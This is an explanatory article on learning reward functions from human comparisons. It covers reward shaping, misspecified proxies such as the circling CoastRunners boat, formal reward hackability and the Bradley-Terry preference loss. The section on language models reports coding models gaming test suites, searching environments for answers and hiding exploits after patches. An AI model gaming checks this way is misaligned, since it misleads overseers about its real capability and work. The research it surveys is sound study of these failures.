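# Learning reward functions from human comparisons of agent behaviour

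## Rewards, trajectories and the idea of learning from comparisons

Learning a reward function from human comparisons is a way to train software agents on tasks where nobody has a usable formula for success. A person watches pairs of short recordings of the agent and says which is better. A program fits a scoring rule to the answers, and the agent trains to score highly under that rule. Robotics researchers had published early versions by 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to large neural networks, video games and simulated robots with many joints.

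The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward.

### A robot learning to walk

When a simulated robot with legs has to learn to walk, the agent is the program that controls it. Many times a second, the agent receives an observation, such as the angle and speed of each joint and the height of the torso, and sends back an action, which sets the torque of each motor. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. In most recent work, the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights.

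One run of the simulation produces a trajectory, the whole sequence of observations and actions. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, perhaps a second or two of walking, that a person can watch as a clip.

The reward function assigns a number to each step. For walking, a designer might award one point for every centimetre the torso moves forward. The return is the sum of these rewards over a trajectory. Suppose one policy makes the robot lunge and fall, earning 6, 2, 0 and 0 over four steps, while another makes it shuffle forward, earning 3 at every step. The lunge contains the best single step, but its return is 8 and the shuffle's is 12, so training favours the shuffle. The sum of rewards over a segment is called the partial return.

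Chance enters both the simulation and many policies, so one policy can produce different trajectories on different runs. Researchers therefore judge a policy π by its expected return. Many of them also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that early rewards count for more:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r(o_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the observation and action at step t, and r is the reward function, the only part of the formula that refers to walking. If the designer rewards backward movement instead, the same procedure will train the robot to walk backwards.

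A reward for walking is easy to write because the simulator already tracks how far the robot has moved. Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as harder cases. The reward has to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, which for a table means camera images, joint positions and perhaps touch. A person can see at a glance whether the table is clear, but it is much harder to specify which images show a clear table, with the plates stacked somewhere sensible and nothing swept onto the floor. A designer can write a rough approximation, but an agent will often maximise it without doing what the designer wanted.

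The true reward is the function that would capture what people want. In benchmark tasks, researchers know this function, so they can hide it from the agent during training and use it afterwards to check the result. Nobody knows the true reward in the table example.

The difficulty also arises outside household robotics. In medicine, a designer who wants an agent to plan treatments has to assign a number to the patient's death. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, call such a value fairly arbitrary and note that its effect on the best policy is hard to investigate except by trial and error. In swarm robotics, where many small robots work together, the goal is for the whole swarm, and it may be unclear how to reward any single robot for its own movements.

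### Ways of conveying a goal

Akrour and colleagues order the ways a person can teach an agent by how much expertise they require. Writing a reward function that assigns a reward to every state requires the most, followed by demonstrating a solution, then correcting an agent's attempt. Ranking two attempts requires the least.

A demonstrator performs the task, for instance by steering the robot with a controller. Imitation learning uses the recording to train a policy to choose the demonstrator's action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstration. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) describes a common version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features such as the agent's speed or whether it has hit a pedestrian. The algorithm repeatedly finds the best policy for the current weights, then adjusts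 the weights so that the demonstration scores higher than every policy found so far. The demonstration must score higher by some margin, because a reward function that gives everything the same number would make every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's.

A good demonstration carries a lot of information. In a simulated cancer-treatment task, where the agent chose drug doses over twelve months, Akrour and colleagues found that inverse reinforcement learning reached the optimal policy in its second iteration. Their own comparison-based method needed about fifteen rankings to match that result.

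A person cannot easily demonstrate how a robot with many joints and a nonhuman body should move. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, point out that teacher and robot usually have different degrees of freedom, so the robot may be unable to reproduce what the teacher did, whereas any behaviour the robot itself has produced is feasible. Demonstration is even harder for a swarm, because the expert can hardly act as one small robot among many and usually does not know what each robot should do. Even where people can demonstrate a task, their performance may fall well short of the best possible.

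Correction requires somewhat less of the person, who improves a trajectory that the agent proposes. This helps when the agent is stuck near a mediocre solution, but the person still has to know which robot movements would be better.

A person could also watch the agent and score each step, with the scores used directly as rewards. However, deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and somebody would have to score all of it. Training a model to predict the scores reduces this work, and W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER system did this in fairly simple settings. Because people take time to react, a score usually concerns something the agent did a moment earlier, so TAMER spread each score over the recent steps.

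The second obstacle is consistency. Someone who gives a stumbling gait 4 out of 10 in the morning may give a similar one 6 in the afternoon, after watching many worse. In Christiano and colleagues' experience of collecting feedback, people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on simulated robotics tasks. They also tested whether comparisons were easier to learn from when human inconsistency played no part. A program supplied either the exact partial return of each segment or only the comparison between two segments. On the robotics tasks, fitting to comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely that predicting them exactly was difficult. On Atari video games, where the experimenters had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

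A person comparing two clips only needs to recognise the better one. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) starts from the idea that an expert may recognise a desired behaviour, or something close to it, without being able to produce it. The person does not need access to the robot's controls or need to know how the learning algorithm works.

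However, each answer carries very little information, at most one bit when the only options are "this one" and "that one". It also doesn't show how much better the preferred clip was. Some pairs are hard to judge, and Akrour and colleagues find that this happens both early and late in training. At the start, all the agent's attempts look equally poor. Towards the end they are all good, and a person is more likely to misrank two attempts when they differ little in quality. A user who sees little progress for their effort may also begin to answer inconsistently, which slows progress further.

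### The method in outline

The agent acts in its environment under its current policy and produces trajectories. The program cuts segments from them and shows pairs to a labeller, usually a person, who says which segment is better. A second neural network, the reward model, takes an observation and an action and returns a number. Training adjusts it so that, in each pair, the segment the labeller preferred tends to receive the higher partial return. The agent then trains on these numbers as it would on any other reward, its behaviour changes, and new segments go to the labeller. The agent learns from a reward model rather than directly from the person because experience is easy to generate and human attention is scarce. Once fitted, the model can score millions of steps that nobody has watched. Christiano and colleagues collected human judgements on less than 1% of their agents' interactions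 with the environment.

### Work before 2017

The 2011 paper by Akrour and colleagues was aimed at swarm robotics, where simulators are slow and unreliable and a robot may have to learn from its own sensor log. In each round, the robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, the program updates its estimate of what the expert values, and the robot uses that estimate to search for a better policy. To describe a run, the program grouped similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and recorded the fraction of time the robot spent in each. It then learned one weight per cluster, which worked much like a reward for time spent in that cluster.

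They tested this on a simulated robot with eight infrared sensors that had to cross a maze. With the learned estimate, the robot reached the goal after showing the expert 39 policies on average, compared with 140 when the expert had to judge every candidate directly. The "expert" was a program that preferred whichever run came closer to the goal or arrived sooner, so the result shows how much a learned estimate can reduce the number of reliable answers needed, but gives little evidence of how well the method works with human answers.

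*APRIL*, published the following year, kept the loop but changed how the program chose the next behaviour to show, to reduce the number of rankings needed. It used the cancer task and mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The policies were small neural networks with two inputs and one output, and a simulated expert again did the ranking. About fifteen rankings were enough to match inverse reinforcement learning on both tasks.

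Wilson and colleagues shortened the clips that the expert had to watch. Both clips in a pair began from the same state and lasted only a few steps, or a few seconds of riding in a bicycle-balancing task. The expert said which clip looked more like the desired behaviour, and the program inferred a target policy from these answers without first learning a general reward function. It learned successfully on all four benchmark tasks. However, the policies relied on hand-chosen features, and the expert was simulated by a program that already had a good policy and answered exactly as the learner assumed an expert would.

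Other researchers in the same years worked with preferences between single actions. In the version Akrour and colleagues describe, the program tries each available action in a given state, follows the current policy to the end of the run, and ranks the actions by their outcomes.

*Programming by Feedback*, published by Akrour and colleagues in 2014, listed weaknesses in both 2012 methods. Akrour's earlier system required experts to watch long demonstrations, which made ranking mistakes more likely. Wilson's used short clips but required advance knowledge of which starting states were worth examining. The 2014 paper added an explicit allowance for the user's errors and tested the approach in simulation and on Nao, a small humanoid robot.

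Christiano and colleagues say that they follow the same basic approach as the 2012 and 2014 papers from Akrour's group. They wanted a method that works when people can recognise the right behaviour but not demonstrate it, lets non-experts teach, scales to large problems and needs little human time. Earlier systems handled small discrete tasks or continuous ones with about four degrees of freedom, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features. Christiano and colleagues call those features hand-coded, which fits Wilson's work better than the 2011 and 2012 systems from Akrour's group, which used clusters derived from the robot's own sensor data. Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, used no hand-engineered features, and worked on Atari games and tasks with dozens of degrees of freedom.

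They also asked people to compare clips of one or two seconds instead of whole trajectories. As a result, they gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, using less than ten times as much human time.

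## How hand-written rewards go wrong

A hand-written reward function is a natural place to start because it takes only a few lines of code and can score every step of training without the human time that comparisons require. But a short formula rarely matches what the designer wants in every situation the agent can reach, and training pushes the agent towards the situations where the two differ.

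### Sparse measures and their substitutes

For many tasks, the simplest and most faithful reward is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is sparse, meaning that almost every step receives zero. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room will fall over thousands of times before it succeeds, and the zero it receives for each failure does not show which attempts were more promising. Designers therefore usually substitute a dense reward, which gives credit for signs of progress. Researchers call any reward function that stands in for the true reward a proxy.

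Engineers also use proxies when they cannot measure the real aim. An online recommender system should perhaps serve its users' well-being, but engineers can count clicks and minutes watched, so they reward those instead.

Adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping. DeepMind (2020) warns that it can change which policy is best, unless the added rewards are "potential-based". In that scheme, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might measure how far along a track the agent is. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is the change in potential, with the later value discounted:

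$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discounted sum of these rewards over a trajectory of T steps is $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, because the intermediate terms cancel. The total depends only on where the agent started and where and when it stopped. Without discounting, an agent that goes round in a loop gains nothing, because it loses on the way back whatever it earned on the way out. Improvised shaping usually lacks this property.

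### The boat race

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats, and most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. Players score points by hitting targets along the route and get none for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would reflect a well-run race, included the game in an internal benchmark and trained an agent to maximise the score.

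OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent that found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing its laps to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was still on average 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

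The learning algorithm had worked correctly. The return is the sum of the rewards for hitting targets. A boat that races to the finish hits each target once, while a boat in the lagoon hits the same three repeatedly until the game ends. Human players know that the aim of a race is to finish, but the reward had no term for finishing. A potential-based reward would have been positive for each advance along the track and negative for each retreat, so circling would have added nothing to the return.

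*AI Finds A Way* (2026) would class this as a flawed reward signal. It separates such cases from those where the scoring rule is reasonable but a bug or missing constraint in the environment lets the agent bypass the task. Designers need to change the reward in the first case and repair the simulator in the second. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

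OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. It also warned that a reward computed by a neural network could have regions of high reward that don't correspond to any real goal. Later work on learned rewards confirmed this problem.

### How practitioners write rewards

A game studio wrote the boat's reward for other purposes, so it shows little about how well specialists write rewards themselves. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

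They then observed 30 people at work. All had research experience with reinforcement learning or had taken an in-depth course on it, and most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to train an agent for a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner of the grid and water in another, and walls block some routes. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it has to return to the water to drink. The aim is to be fed for as many of the 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

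In this task, the true measure can itself be used as the reward. It gives 1 for each step when the agent is fed and 0 otherwise, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants shaped their rewards.

Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each participant's reward function and checked how well it did on the real task. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the functions led to the right behaviour, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners.

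Most of the mistakes came from using the reward to rate how good each situation was. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The ranking is sensible, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time. It collects 0.3 on most steps if it stays by the water and keeps drinking, whereas if it sets off for the food, it may become thirsty on the way and collect −1 at every step until it gets back. The best policy under this reward is therefore to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

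About 83% of participants reasoned about how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. One participant noted that an agent with a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food", but still gave that state a reward of 0.5. The reward function failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

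### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

A reward function can encode the task correctly and still be hard to learn from. The difficulty depends on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted if it performs better than some alternative under the algorithm and settings the designer used, but worse than that alternative across a wider range of them. Trial and error encourages overfitting because designers keep changes that improve results with the particular algorithm they are using.

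To measure how much the best reward function depends on the training settings, the researchers generated 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty and trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. They ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.07 when the discount factor went from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. Finding the best reward function for one setting would therefore have given a designer almost no guide to which one to use with another.

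They repeated the exercise with four algorithms and 107 reward functions written by participants. Five of the six pairs of algorithms had a tau between −0.08 and 0.13, and the sixth reached 0.25. In the most extreme case, with the same reward function, agents using DDQN accumulated an average of 232,055 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, while agents using A2C accumulated 107. This overstates the difference because it is the largest gap out of many. Thirty further runs gave a range of about 95,000 to 183,000 for the DDQN average, but the upper limit for A2C was still only about 59,000.

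The participants showed the same tendency. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had discarded a function that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is loose because a much better result under any one of the three algorithms is enough, and it ignores the participant's own settings. The study also covered only one small task. Still, a real robot's reward may have many more than four terms, and there is often no true measure to check it against.

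Some errors can be detected before training. Knox, Allievi and Banzhaf (2023) developed eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to autonomous driving. The checks do not depend on the learning algorithm.

### Stronger agents and sudden failures

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) examined what happens as agents get better at maximising a flawed reward. They used four simulators: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes. For each, they wrote a true reward and at least one flawed proxy, nine proxies in all. They trained agents on the proxies and used the true rewards only for evaluation.

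Some proxies included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly. Others used a different quantity to measure the same concept, or measured the right thing in only part of the environment. Pan and colleagues then varied the number of parameters in the agent's neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there an abrupt change? |
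|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Health costs underweighted | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political costs left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement underweighted | No | No |
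| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

The average-speed case shows how an abrupt change can happen. Cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The agent controls some of the cars, and a model of human driving controls the rest. The true reward favours short commutes, while the proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp. Cars on the highway then never had to slow down, and because they greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, the average speed rose. But the people on the ramp were stuck, so the average commute became much longer.

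A designer who tested this reward with a small network would have seen cars merging normally. Pan and colleagues call such shifts in behaviour phase transitions and point out that they come with little warning, so trends from smaller agents do not predict them.

Besides network size, the precision of the agent's actions and the length of training also mattered. When the agent could control its cars' acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although that proxy is classed as harmless in the table.

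A proxy reward can fail even when it correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues compared the two over 30 trajectories from the same policy and found a positive correlation in most cases, including some where reward hacking occurred. Only the proxy that replaced commute time with speed had a negative correlation. A correlation measured this way describes the agent's current behaviour, so it is little help in predicting whether the two rewards will agree on behaviour the agent has yet to discover.

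Four of the nine proxies did no harm as networks grew, and in Riverraid the larger agents trained to avoid shooting typically scored better on the true reward too. Some of the failures also depend on whose aims define the true reward. The larger insulin agents reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin, which counts as a failure only for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment.

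Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without access to the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they tried scored below 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

### When a proxy is hackable

These experiments show that some proxies fail and others do not. A mathematical question follows: can a proxy differ from the true reward and still be safe to maximise? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

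$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two reward functions. This means an agent can switch from one policy to another with a higher proxy return but a lower true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true value of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2), so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, it is unhackable, because although the robot may neglect the kitchen, no change that raises the proxy can lower the true value.

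Whether a proxy is hackable can depend on small differences in true value. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth 2.5 and the kitchen is worth 3.

So far the robot either cleans a room or does not. If it can also decide at random whether to clean a room, the proxy that ignored the kitchen is no longer safe. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else. Its expected return is 0.6 under both reward functions. Another policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, so its expected return is 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward. The first policy therefore scores 0.1 higher under the proxy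 even though its true return is 0.9 lower.

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions unhackable if no change of policy raises expected return under one while lowering it under the other. They prove that, if the agent can use any policy, including random ones, two functions are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same return. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so if policies are plotted as points with these frequencies as coordinates, each reward function has a direction in which it increases. When two functions have different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, and if the set of policies has no gaps, a policy exists at the end of that step. The result still holds if the agent is restricted to policies that are close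 to the best or nearly free of randomness.

When the set of policies is finite, the small step may not reach another policy in the set, and safe proxies can exist. The original theorem says that they always do, provided that at least two policies differ in their frequencies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the policies do not all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other, any proxy that distinguishes them must either rank them in the same order or reverse it.

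The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking for nearly every proxy that leaves something out, but it does not show that training will find the harmful policy. The definition treats a tiny loss of true return the same as a disaster, and it counts policies that no training process would plausibly reach. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a dishwashing reward is hackable because a policy could solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, but an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy. Pan and colleagues' harmless proxies are presumably hackable in this sense too. The practical advice is to limit the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and to check the trained policy before using it.

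### Language models and automatic scores

Language models that write software are often rewarded for passing a test suite, a set of automatic checks on whether code behaves correctly. Passing the tests is a proxy for the true aim, which is code that does what the user asked, and a model can sometimes pass without solving the problem.

Developers also use test suites to compare finished models on benchmarks. If a model cheats during training, the reward reinforces the cheating and changes its later behaviour. Cheating on a benchmark doesn't change the model, but it misleads people about what the model can do.

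*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports experiments that trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for 500 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,461 hard programming tasks. A checker with a known weakness supplied the reward. A stricter checker audited the results without influencing training, as the hidden true reward did for Pan and colleagues. The design follows a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in having the models learn about the weakness either from their instructions or from synthetic documents about the testing environment, which they read before reinforcement learning began.

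*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 finished models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Of two related DeepSeek models, the one given reinforcement learning after its initial training took shortcuts substantially more often. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, which suggests that their training suppressed cheating only when they could solve the task honestly.

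Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found a similar concentration on hard problems. Nearly every model searched the test environment for an answer, although it contained none. Gui argues that the models learned to do this in training environments where the answer was available. The DeepSeek comparison is consistent with that explanation, but observing finished models cannot establish where the behaviour came from.

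Judging whether a model cheated is difficult. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of the ambiguity by altering tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions will fail the tests, so a model that passes must have exploited them.

Instructions also have a large effect on how often agents cheat. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) reports that agents tried to use information that gave away the solution in 58.7% to 91.0% of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of software repair tasks. With an added instruction to solve the problem independently, they still did so in 9.4% to 14.2% of runs. A cheating rate therefore describes a model together with its prompt.

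A benchmark score can become almost meaningless as a result. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent setup, and the estimate depended on how it scored those attempts:

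| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR had no data on several of the most informative long tasks after discarding the attempts, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The figures concern test scores and do not show what rewards OpenAI used in training.

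### Patching the reward after each failure

A designer could argue that every failure in this section has an obvious fix. OpenAI could have rewarded the boat for finishing, and Pan and colleagues could have measured commute time. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill write in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) that practitioners usually do edit the reward and retrain. They accept that this can eventually produce a usable reward, but suspect that it is slow and requires expertise many designers lack.

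Repairing a flawed reward does help. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a system that repairs rubrics, the lists of criteria an automatic grader uses to score a language model's answers. An adversary looks for answers that score higher than they should, the system rewrites the rubric, and the adversary tries again. In 247 of 293 cases, the adversary found a new exploit after the first repair, and a second round then patched it. In a larger set of 2,796 tasks, rewriting the rubric reduced the exploit's average lead over an honest answer from 0.43 to 0.01, but the honest answer scored higher on only 33% of those tasks, up from 0.1%.

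*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found that exploitation persisted unless a patch repaired the reward function itself. It extended a cycle of exploitation and patching to 100 rounds in simulated settings that included drug patents and credit cards, and new loopholes kept accumulating to the end. Many patches blocked only the visible form of an exploit. The models then followed the wording of the new rule but kept the underlying method, which became harder to see.

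A designer also has to notice a failure before patching it. A burning boat going in circles is easy to spot, but a designer who looks only at average speed could mistake cars waiting on a ramp for ordinary congestion. Users of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs to score well on an evaluation function the user writes, regularly face this problem. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), one user describes the "lot of effort" needed to close the loopholes. An automatic critic caught many common loopholes before the search began, but others emerged during it. Because behaviour can change abruptly as agents improve, a reward patched until a small agent behaves well may fail again with a larger one.

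Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a compromise that uses human comparisons to make the repairs. The designer writes a proxy, and a neural network learns a correction g that the program adds to it:

$$\hat{r}(s, a, s') = \hat{r}_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

The agent trains on the current reward, and a labeller compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as an existing controller. When the labeller prefers the trajectory with the higher proxy reward, training keeps the correction close to zero. Otherwise, it mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour the labeller rejected, on the assumption that most flawed reward functions give too much reward to something bad. For the boat, this would mean removing the reward for circling and leaving the rest of the score unchanged.

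On Pan and colleagues' benchmarks, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons to reach good performance than learning a whole reward function from scratch. A program labelled the comparisons using the true reward, so the experiments don't test how well people would judge these trajectories.

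## Turning comparisons into a reward function

A labeller says which of two clips they prefer, but training the agent requires a numerical reward for every step. Researchers therefore assume a preference model, a formula for how likely a labeller is to prefer one clip to another under a given reward function. They then look for the reward function that makes the labeller's actual answers most probable.

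### Recording the answers

Christiano and colleagues stored each answer as a triple of the two segments and a label μ, which divided a total weight of 1 between them. The preferred segment got 1 and the other got 0, or each got 0.5 if the labeller judged them equally good. If the labeller pressed the "can't tell" key, the program discarded the pair.

One of the simulated robotics tasks, keeping a pendulum pointing upwards, shows why a tie differs from "can't tell". Two clips of a fallen pendulum are a tie, and that label correctly trains the reward model to score them alike. In other clips the pendulum was off the side of the screen. If the program had recorded pairs with such a clip as ties, it would have trained the model to treat an unseen pendulum as being as good as whatever the other clip showed.

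The instructions also told labellers to judge only what happened in the clip. In the Atari games, this meant giving an agent no credit for having more lives left or being on a later level. This matches the usual preference model, which depends only on the rewards inside each segment. Researchers dispute whether people judge clips this way, and some prefer a model based on regret, meaning how far a segment's actions fall short of the best ones.

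### From summed rewards to a probability

The reward model $\hat{r}$ gives a number to each step, and the program adds these numbers up to get a predicted partial return for each segment, $R_A$ and $R_B$. The probability that the labeller prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{R_A}$ gives the second, so the probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. When the sums are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 raises it to 73%, and a difference of 3 to 95%. The formula therefore describes a labeller who is close to guessing when two clips are about equally good and who rarely picks the worse clip when the difference is large.

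The sum has no discount factor, so the formula assumes the labeller doesn't care when in the clip something good happens. Christiano and colleagues note that discounting would also have been reasonable.

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s as a way to work out tournament results. It lets a statistician score a set of wines using tasters' comparisons of two at a time, and then predict the choice between two wines that nobody has compared with each other. Economists and psychologists use a more general version, the Luce-Shepard choice rule, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value.

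Elo ratings in chess use the same curve, in different units, to predict how often one player will beat another from the difference in their ratings. A difference of 1 in summed reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. A chess player has a single rating based on past games, but a clip's rating is the sum of the scores a neural network gives to each step, so the network can rate a clip that no labeller has seen.

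### The loss

To fit the network, the program needs a measure of how badly its predictions match the labels. Christiano and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the stored triples:

$$L = -\sum \left[\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)\right]$$

When the labeller has picked one clip, the loss for that pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to that choice. The loss is close to 0 when this probability is near 1, and grows as the probability falls. Minimising the total loss over all pairs is the same as maximising the probability of the recorded answers under the model.

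Suppose the reward model currently assigns rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to the three steps of segment A, and 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2 to the three steps of segment B. The sums are 1 and 0, so the model predicts a probability of 0.731 that the labeller will prefer A.

Training then moves each reward against its gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when that reward rises slightly. The derivative of the loss with respect to $R_A$ is $P(A \succ B) - \mu_A$. Each step's reward counts once in $R_A$, so this is also the gradient for every step of A. The gradient for every step of B has the opposite sign.

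| Label | Loss | Gradient on each step of A | Gradient on each step of B | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred | 0.313 | −0.269 | +0.269 | Raises A, lowers B |
| B preferred | 1.313 | +0.731 | −0.731 | Lowers A, raises B |
| Tie | 0.813 | +0.231 | −0.231 | Brings the sums together |
| Can't tell | None | None | None | None |

Labels that contradict the prediction have the strongest effect. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, because the formula has no separate outcome for "equally good". The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.693, when the two clips' reward sums are equal.

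### Working out which steps mattered

The three steps of A all receive the same gradient. If the labeller prefers A and the program moves each reward by a tenth of its gradient, A's rewards change from 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to about 0.527, 0.227 and 0.327. The labeller may have liked only the last step, but the label doesn't record which steps they liked. In practice, training changes the network's weights rather than changing the rewards directly, so the rewards for some steps may change more than others because of the network, whatever the labeller thought of each step.

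Comparing many overlapping clips provides information about individual steps. Suppose one clip shows a robot pushing off, swinging its leg and wobbling, and another shows it swinging its leg, wobbling and landing. The swing and the wobble add the same amount to both clips' total rewards, so the label depends only on whether pushing off is better than landing. Real clips almost never share identical observations, but a network tends to give similar rewards to similar observations. Over hundreds of labels, movements that appear mostly in preferred clips are therefore likely to get higher rewards, while the effects on movements equally common in preferred and rejected clips largely cancel.

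In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) make this averaging explicit by replacing the neural network with a decision tree, which sorts steps into groups by features such as an aircraft's altitude or roll. The program first uses the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate a score for each trajectory. It then divides each score equally among the trajectory's steps and sets each group's reward to the average share of its steps. For example, suppose a good trajectory of ten steps has a score of 10, and a bad one has a score of 0. A group with six steps from the good trajectory and two from the bad one gets a reward of 0.75, while a group with four from the good and eight from the bad gets 0.33.

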